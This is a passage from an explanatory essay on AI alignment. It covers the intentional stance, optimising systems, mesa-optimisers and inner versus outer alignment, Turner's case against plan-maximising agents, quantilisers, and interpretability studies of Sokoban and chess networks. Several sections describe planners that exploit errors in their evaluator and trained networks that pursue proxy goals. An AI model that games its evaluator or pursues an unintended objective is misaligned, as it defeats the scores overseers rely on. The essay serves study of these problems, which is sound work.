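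Dennett admitted that such predictions fail where the design is not optimal. In Rybka's game against Zappa, anyone who assumed that Rybka wanted the best result would have expected it to keep its pawn and accept the draw. Zappa's operator expected the sacrifice because he knew how Rybka scored positions, so he was predicting from the design stance. After seeing a few such games, an observer without that knowledge could revise the goal to "avoid a draw when ahead in material". Dennett expects people to respond to a failed prediction this way, and they tend to adjust the goals or information they have ascribed before they give up the assumption of rationality. The revised goal is close to what the code does, but the observer reaches it only after a prediction has failed.

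A common objection is that this makes goals depend on the observer, since Martians who could predict every human movement from physics would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to us. Dennett replies in *The intentional stance* that the Martians would miss patterns in human behaviour that are objective but visible only from that stance. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* applies the idea to AI safety and recommends that people stop arguing about whether a system "is an agent" and instead ask how much sense it makes, given what they know, to treat it as one.

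Alex Flint, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different behavioural test. He defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it on the way. The bottle cap fails this test too, because it does nothing to return a water molecule that someone moves outside. A growing tree passes, although no part of it is a separate optimiser. An 8-puzzle program also passes if it makes a new plan whenever somebody shifts a tile. Its target is the solved board under any heuristic that gets it there, which agrees with the result of changing the heuristic in A\*. For hill climbing, the targets are the states where the climb ends.

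Readers of Flint's proposal pointed out that it also covers a black hole that draws in nearby matter and a metal bar whose temperature evens out. Flint accepted the black hole example and agreed that he had not yet defined agency. Whether a system qualifies also depends on which target states are chosen. A satellite with no engine doesn't return to its orbit after a push, but it does tend to end up as wreckage on the ground. A program that finds the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation optimises in the everyday sense, but it doesn't move towards the answer along a path that could be disturbed, as Flint requires, or search for it, as Hubinger and colleagues require.

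Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP why he would look inside the system. He imagined training a program on small mazes that all have a green arrow at the exit. One resulting program might head for the exit and another for the arrow. They behave identically on every training maze and differ only when the arrow is in the middle of a larger one. Similarly, behaviour in training can't distinguish a program that searches for a goal from one that follows rules of thumb. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that training selects mostly on behaviour and that researchers know little about the insides of neural networks. Hubinger agreed with both points. He replied that when two programs behave identically in training, which one results depends only on the training method's tendency to produce one kind of mechanism rather than another, and that this tendency concerns internal structure.

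However, his definition may exclude many capable systems. An expert can recognise a good move without comparing it with many others. In a program, the knowledge can be in the generator, as with the rules for solving *ax + b = cx + d*. Such a program reliably solves equations but has no score to inspect. In the discussion of Flint's account, one critic of the definition preferred to ask whether a system does something like reasoning, and regarded "search" and a separate inner objective as less natural categories. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective, but they assume it is sufficient and leave examining that assumption to later work.

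### Agents that look for the highest rating

If a system selects plans by a score, it matters how it uses the score. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that designers should not build agents that aim to find the plans an evaluator rates highest. In his example, one part of a system proposes plans for making diamonds, and an evaluator predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. If the first part works perfectly, it finds the plan with the highest prediction among all possible plans, which is probably one that exploits an error in the evaluator. Improving the evaluator doesn't remove the conflict, because the first part is still searching for errors that the evaluator has to avoid.

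Turner illustrated this with two schoolchildren, one who cares about working hard and behaving well, and one who cares about getting a high rating from his mental picture of his mother. At first both work hard. As the second child gets smarter, he notices that things unrelated to work also raise the rating, such as spending time near a teacher his mother likes. Eventually he looks for anything that would make the imagined mother give him an enormous rating.

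Turner considers evaluation dangerous only when finding the highest-rated plan is the whole aim and the search covers every plan, including those that would corrupt the rating. Somebody who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is safe enough, because few of the five are likely to be badly overrated.

In the discussion that followed, one person replied that planning may be too useful to give up. They argued that if one designer holds back and another builds a system that maximises as hard as it can, the second system will win in a fair competition. Turner thought the maximiser would lose, because it wastes effort defending its evaluator against its own search. A sensible agent would predict that searching every plan leads to a bad choice, and would avoid the parts of the space where deceptive plans are likely.

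Turner's critics answered that an agent that closes off part of the search space still picks the highest-rated plan from the rest. They added that people search very narrowly, yet still talk themselves into destructive ideologies. Turner replied that such cases usually involve someone else working to persuade the victim, but he accepted that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had assumed.

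Others suggested drawing a plan at random from the plausible ones, with a preference for high scores, instead of taking the maximum. One participant tried to show that this is still a form of maximisation. Let *p* be the probability of a plan under ordinary planning. Suppose an agent chooses its probabilities to make the average score as high as possible, minus a penalty for departing from *p* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ). The best choice is to pick each plan with a probability proportional to

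```
p × e^score
```

Here is an example with three types of plan:

| Plan | Ordinary probability | Score | Probability of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 90% | 1 | 51.5% |
| Good | 9.99% | 3 | 42.2% |
| Faulty but overrated | 0.01% | 8 | 6.3% |

A maximiser would always choose the faulty plan, so the penalty helps a great deal. But if the faulty plan scored 20 instead of 8, the agent with the penalty would choose it 99.99 per cent of the time. A quantiliser's risk, by contrast, has a limit that doesn't depend on the size of the error. The participants also established that the formula finds the best probability distribution over plans, not the best single plan, so it doesn't make random sampling equivalent to taking the best plan.

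Turner's warning applies differently to the programs in the table. A\*'s goal test prevents an error in the heuristic from producing a false solution, but hill climbing and depth-limited chess have no such protection. A separate test protects the result only if the test is sound, and the AlphaEvolve evaluator that accepted nearly equal distances as equal was unsound.

### When nobody wrote the score

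In machine learning, programmers write the training objective but not the finished program. Training is a search through possible settings of a network's connections, and Hubinger and colleagues call the score that guides it the *base objective*. If the search happens to produce a network that also searches, they call the network a **mesa-optimiser** (from the Greek for "below") and its own criterion the *mesa-objective*. Nobody chose that criterion, which only had to produce good results in training. In one of their examples, a program earns a reward for reaching doors, all of which happen to be red. It may come to head for red things, and in a new maze with blue doors it would skilfully find its way to red things instead of the doors.

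Hubinger and colleagues therefore separate two problems. *Outer alignment* is making the base objective match what the programmers intend, much like closing the specification gap. *Inner alignment* is making the network's own criterion match the base objective. This resembles closing the scoring gap, but anyone can read the formula in a hand-written program, while researchers studying a network first have to find out whether it contains a search at all. They can still change the score and watch the result, but they have to do so through the network's internal values.

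The most detailed example so far comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in planner. Of its 96 internal maps of the board, 59 store planned movements. For instance, a high value on a square in one map means that a box there will move to the right.

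The network starts short path segments at the boxes and the targets and extends them towards each other, a few squares at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it. When two paths for the same box compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the stored values. Clearing what the 59 maps carried over from the previous step lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent. Clearing a random 37 of them lowered it by 41.3 per cent, while clearing the 37 maps that don't store paths lowered it by only 10.5 per cent. They could change the player's action 86 per cent of the time by editing the values for box movements. They also made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, and the network, trained only on 10 × 10 boards, solved a 40 × 40 one.

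Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the network is a mesa-optimiser, with an internal measure of value that differs from its training reward. That reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but the network's path values don't reflect path length. The network still tends to choose short routes, because the two ends of a shorter route meet sooner. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths.

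Whether this satisfies Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represented". The path values act as scores when two paths compete. The preference for short routes comes from the order in which the network builds its paths, and no score in the network represents it. Similarly, a search that spreads outwards one step at a time finds a shortest path without comparing lengths. Anyone who took the path values to be the whole objective would miss this preference. The detailed analysis covers one trained network, although the main components also appeared in four others.

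A study of a chess network found that the move reached by its learned search was not always the move it played. The network, Leela Chess Zero, is normally combined with a tree search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) explains that the network takes a single board and gives every legal move a probability. Choosing the most probable move, without any tree search, is enough for strong play, and earlier work by Jenner and colleagues had shown that the network represents later moves in a line of play. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that each of the network's 15 layers would have produced. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong.

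The look-ahead appeared to work normally in these "forgotten" puzzles. A simple decoder could recover the player's move after next with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles the network solved. The network's separate estimate of the game's outcome also favoured the position after the correct move in 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. But 87 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

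To measure this caution, Sandmann and colleagues used the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, such as king safety and threats. They found that the network's later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When they shifted its internal values away from guarding against the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 that it had previously missed and miss 129 that it had previously solved. The training objective did not cause the failures on the forgotten puzzles. The network is trained to match the moves that tree search favours, and when the researchers ran that search on those puzzles, an average of 93 per cent of the search went to the correct move.

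The effect of this caution depends on how much search is available, as it does for hand-written scores. When the network chooses without search, its caution changes the move. With enough tree search, Leela still finds the right move, but the caution makes the search longer. On puzzles the network already solves, the final layer reduces the search needed. Sandmann and colleagues ran these causal tests on only one network, and the Stockfish terms only roughly approximate what the network represents.

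Both examples are specialised networks for board puzzles with fixed rules. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a substantial gap between explaining particular behaviours in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and explaining reasoning, planning or deception in the largest current systems. Replacing internal values to see what changes gives strong evidence but takes a lot of computation, and the quicker methods are more approximate. Claims about the objectives of the largest systems therefore still rest largely on behaviour, which can't distinguish Hubinger's two maze programs unless someone moves the arrow.
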